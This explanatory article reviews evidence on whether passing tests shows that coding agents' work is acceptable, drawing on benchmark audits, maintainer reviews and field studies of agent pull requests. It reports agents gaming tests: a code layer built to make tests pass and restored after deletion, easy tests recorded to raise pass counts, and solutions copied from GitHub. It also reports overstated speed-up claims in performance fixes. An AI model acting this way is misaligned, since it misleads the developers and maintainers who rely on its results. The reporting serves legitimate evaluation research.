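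The agents had concluded that the tests were misleading and built a layer of code that moved events around to match them. The actual problem was that the game did not wait correctly for the player's input. When Bau asked the agents to delete the layer, many tests that had passed only because of it began to fail, so the agents put it back. Protecting passing tests, which had helped keep the C compiler working, preserved a mistake in this case.

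With close guidance and new tools for analysing the code, Bau reduced the failures to three. The agents then got stuck again and began recording easy new tests that raised the number of passes. Traces of the original misunderstanding remained throughout the code, even in variable names. Bau eventually discarded more than 200,000 lines and started again with written lessons from the first attempt. By May, the second attempt was going better but still had problems.

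### The missing comparison runs

A good oracle and many visible tests do not guarantee success, since Bau's first attempt had both and did not succeed. Nobody repeated the successful projects with less support. Changes in support during a project give some evidence of what each kind contributed, but the agents' code and instructions usually changed too.

The choice of project also affects the results. Every project in the first table except OpenAI's product reproduced existing software or followed published standards, so engineers could take much of the specification, and often the tests, from other people's work. A company building an unusual new product would have to create more of the specification and tests itself, as OpenAI's engineers did.

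The reported costs cover tokens but not the engineers' time or the years of work behind the tests and original programs. For instance, the $1,100 for Cloudflare's project leaves out the week the manager spent on it and the work that went into the Next.js test suite.

Failed projects may also have gone unreported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor sell models or coding tools, and Cloudflare sells hosting for websites built with its framework, so all four benefit from publicising successes. The NetHack contest partly avoids this problem because its leaderboard shows weak entries as well as strong ones.

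## Passing tests and acceptable work in real projects

The Rust version of Bun passed every test before the merge and still had 19 regressions. Benchmark tests can also be incomplete, which makes agents look better than they are, or unfair, which makes them look worse. Even a good test suite leaves out much of what maintainers consider before they accept a change.

### How a wrong patch passes

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and a SWE-bench task asked agents to make it handle missing data. The developers' fix drops every pair in which either value is missing. One agent's patch drops missing x values and missing y values separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths.

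The benchmark's test removed x and y from the same rows, so the lists stayed the same length and the patch passed. But if the data are (1, 1), (2, 4), (missing, 9) and (4, 16), the agent's version keeps three x values and four y values, and stops with an error.

To find more cases like this, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. They ran these tests on the developers' fixes and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were inadequate. They identified 36 tasks with inadequate tests, some of which belong to both benchmarks. In the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong, as were 170 of 599 in the 23 Lite tasks.

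Yu and colleagues also fixed errors in the program that reads the test results. Together, the corrections exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as successes. Removing these false successes changed 11 of the 45 rankings on Verified, but the leading agent's score fell only from 55% to 53.6%. The true effect may be larger, because GPT-4o's tests could have missed other faults. These agents date from 2024, and newer ones may fail in different ways.

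### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

More recent audits have found that benchmarks often reject correct work too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automated filter had flagged. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, they most often chose incomplete tests as the main problem. Other common faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

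Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2 and dropped another 89. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Main defect | Repaired | Dropped | Usual effect on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct work can fail |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Correct work can fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work can fail |
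| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Incomplete tests | 1 | 33 | Wrong work can pass |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

One dropped task came from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The agent had to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

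In a task from vuls, a security scanner, the hidden test required the scanner to list an application as "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task before the repair. Once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems that attempted the task solved it. To check repairs like this one, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution wrote code from the new instructions, and that code had to pass the hidden tests.

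Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired benchmark. The old top score was 80.3%, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of the repairs, because the model and the set of tasks both changed. Dan and colleagues also cut off internet access, which makes the tasks harder for agents. In an earlier check, one model had copied solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those without access to the site.

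The repairs make the scores a better measure of whether agents can follow the instructions. But many of the repairs stated a requirement more exactly, which is itself a form of support. A score of 99.4% therefore shows how well an agent does after engineers have spent hundreds of hours making the instructions and tests agree, and few real requests get that much attention.

### What reviewers find in code that passes

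Maintainers also care about tests, documentation and style, which hidden tests rarely measure. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early attempt to check these as well. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large, well-documented open-source projects, in environments METR had prepared. It passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge.

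| Problem found in review | Failed the hidden tests (11 attempts) | Passed the hidden tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Passing the hidden tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but the other problems were about as common in the four attempts that passed as in those that failed. The reviewers, who don't maintain the projects, roughly estimated that fixing those four would take a person an average of 26 minutes each. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for the tasks.

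In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests. These covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know which pull requests came from agents.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for how much such decisions vary. For example, if maintainers would accept an agent's patches on 34% of tasks, the adjusted rate is 50% (34 divided by 68). On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

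Some rejected patches did not fix the reported bug or broke other code, which were functional faults the hidden tests had missed. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. The mix of problems varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had far fewer patches that failed the tests but many more that maintainers rejected only for quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality, while GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Claude models.

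The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The study covered three projects with at most two reviewers for each, so it cannot show whether the code or the reviewers caused this difference.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

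### Grading by maintainers' standards

Newer models do better on such standards but still score much lower than on ordinary tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and listed what a patch needs before they would merge it. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other patches get points for meeting the remaining criteria, so the score is not the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

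FrontierCode's task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the agent also gets the project's rules for testing, formatting and style. FrontierCode checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original code, where they must fail, as a benchmark's fail-to-pass tests must.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning in a program through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was correct, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would be separated from the rest. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the patch, even though the patch would have passed a test of the current output.

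Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on a revised version, 54.6%, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that this version gives no credit to agents that look up a solution online, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Cognition has since released version 2.0. The 54.6% score covers only the hardest tasks in the set, so the gap between it and the near-perfect scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2 doesn't show how much the quality criteria alone lower the results.

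### How agents change a project's tests

Pull requests from real projects show what agents do with test suites that they and their users will later depend on. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 that showed no sign of an agent. All were merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 Java projects.

Overall, 60.1% of the agent-supported requests and 59.4% of the others changed test code. But among requests of the same size in the same project, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent had taken part. If half of a project's human requests change tests, about 62% of its agent-supported ones would.

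The overall figures can hide this difference if agents do more of their work in projects that test less. These invented numbers show how:

| Requests that changed tests | Human | Agent-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Project with many tests | 160 of 200 (80%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |
| Project with few tests | 80 of 200 (40%) | 156 of 300 (52%) |
| Both projects | 240 of 400 (60%) | 244 of 400 (61%) |

Agents add tests more often in both projects, but the totals are almost equal because three-quarters of the agents' work is in the project with few tests. Pooling projects can hide a difference like this in any field study.

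Agent-supported requests added tests more often than human ones but changed or deleted existing tests less often. The odds were 1.50 to 1.58 times as high for adding tests, 0.70 to 0.76 times as high for changing them, and 0.51 to 0.77 times as high for deleting them. This fits the benchmark by Shang and colleagues, in which agents tended to leave outdated tests alone as long as those tests passed. The difference may also arise because developers give agents more work that needs new tests, such as self-contained features.

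In the 95 projects that Milanese and colleagues could build, tests covered the changed code about equally well in both groups. But coverage measures only which lines the tests run, not whether the tests would detect a mistake. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit checks of the result. Milanese and colleagues, by contrast, found that tests added with an agent's help were more likely than human ones to check a result. Both findings can be true, because Banik gives no human figure for comparison and some of the changes counted may only alter setup code.

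Existing tests may also give agents little feedback on new code. Dipongkor and colleagues studied 4,882 agent pull requests and found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the added lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, according to Milanese and colleagues. When agents changed both code and tests, their test changes increased this coverage in 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In an ordinary project, the test suite may therefore pass without running most of the code an agent has just written.

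### Speed improvements that nobody measured

A test of a program's output can't show whether a change made the program faster. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had submitted to 582 projects. The agents changed tests in 37% of the fixes and included a performance test or benchmark in 11%. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on, and they were no more likely to accept a fix that came with tests.

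One fix, in the scheduling software Cal.com, did include a performance test. Devin reported that the fix had cut the time to find free appointments from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. The test allowed two seconds, and a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second. The project merged the change 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it, and nobody in the discussion reported repeating the measurement.

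Qi and colleagues reran 30 of agents' merged performance fixes, all of which had changed a test. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. The sample is small and excludes fixes without test changes, so these shares may not apply to agents' performance fixes in general.

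Of the 23 rejected fixes that the researchers could rerun, only six produced the claimed gain. Maintainers may therefore have filtered out some bad fixes, but the two samples are not comparable. The rejected fixes all came with a reported measurement, and the researchers tested each one only three times, mostly on workloads that agents had written.

Acceptance depended more on which project the agent submitted its work to. The acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the project, and from 33% to 84% with the project's earlier merge rate for other agent requests. Agents may do better work in some projects, or some maintainers may trust them more. A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence that a project's tests or code help agents succeed.

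### Well-kept projects and larger gains

Data from companies suggest that teams with better-kept code gain more from AI. TeamDay's *Stanford* reports that Stanford researchers matched 46 teams that used AI with 46 similar teams that didn't. The median gain was about 10%, but gains varied widely between teams. A combined score for tests, type declarations, documentation and modular structure accounted for 40% of that variation (R² = 0.40). If this rests on only 46 teams, the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 60%.

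Even a strong correlation would not show that adding tests makes agents more useful. A team with good engineers and enough time may write more tests, keep its code tidy and give agents better instructions. Clean projects may also be newer or smaller. *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (AI Engineer, 2025), another talk from the same Stanford research, lists project maturity and codebase size among the factors that affect gains. The combined score also cannot show whether tests matter more than documentation or structure.

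Estimated gains also depend on how researchers measure them. In an interview with Aviator (2026), the Stanford researcher Yegor Denisov-Blanch said his group measures developers' output from source code and usually avoids the word "productivity". In the talk, an apparent 30–40% rise in output shrank once the estimate accounted for rework, because repairing faulty AI code also produces commits. A well-tested project might have less rework because tests catch mistakes early, or because its developers are more careful.

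A team's success with AI could also be partly the cause of its better test suite, rather than the result. GitClear's *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* reports that the heaviest AI users produced almost 15 times as much lasting change to test code each week as people who didn't use AI. GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work, suggests that AI makes tests easier to write.

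In Trivedi and Schmitt's matched repositories, cleaner structure did not raise an agent's success rate. This does not necessarily contradict the Stanford correlation, because both versions of each repository had working tests, and the tasks were single changes that the agent nearly always completed. The Stanford score includes tests and documentation, and the data cover teams over a longer period. The two results can't establish whether clean structure helps more over time or whether the other parts of the score explain the correlation.

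### Projects before and after adopting agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents, using similar projects without agents as controls. Comparing each project with its own past removes some differences between teams. In projects that had not used AI coding tools before, monthly commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%. In projects that already used AI-assisted editors, neither changed significantly. Code complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%.

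A larger volume of new code does not easily explain the increase in the second group. The increase is consistent with SlopCodeBench's controlled results, where agents' code usually became more complex as they extended it. But the field study does not show whether this complexity later made the agents less successful, and SlopCodeBench found little sign that it did.

Guidance in the repository may reduce the harm agents do to code quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) grouped projects by how developed their AI configuration was, based on files such as written instructions for agents. After adopting agents, projects at the lowest level had the largest decline on every measure of code quality. Projects at higher levels had a larger increase in code added, 69% compared with 48%. At the highest level, however, the share of duplicated lines rose by 31%, possibly because these projects used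 agents most heavily.

This agrees with SlopCodeBench, where written guidance also led to cleaner code. It also doesn't conflict with the weak results for instruction files, since those experiments measured whether agents completed single tasks, not what happened to the code over months. Still, developers who write careful instructions may also review agents' work more carefully, so the files may explain only part of the effect.

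Older surveys add little evidence. The 2024 survey of 39,000 professionals by DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, linked AI adoption to 7.2% lower delivery stability, according to *The copilot paradox* (Maric, 2026). But most AI tools then were assistants, not agents that could work alone for hours, and the correlation does not show whether better-tested projects avoided the problem.

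*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) finds that studies also disagree about how long agents' code lasts after a merge, and that they measure it in different ways. For example, some count lines and others count whole files. Even a consistent measure would be hard to interpret, since code can last for years because it works well or because nobody uses it.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open. Within the same set of projects, the variance between projects was 1.76 times as large for agents' requests as for human ones. These figures don't show which features of a project matter. A request may close quickly because the code is easy to change, because the tests make it easy to check, or because a maintainer happens to be available.

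In January 2026, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* listed the effect of a project's code quality on agents as a question for future research. A company with many poorly tested projects could study the effect of tests by adding them to a random half of the projects before introducing agents to all of the projects. It would then have to compare the two halves on accepted work, later repairs and review time, and account for the effort of writing the tests.
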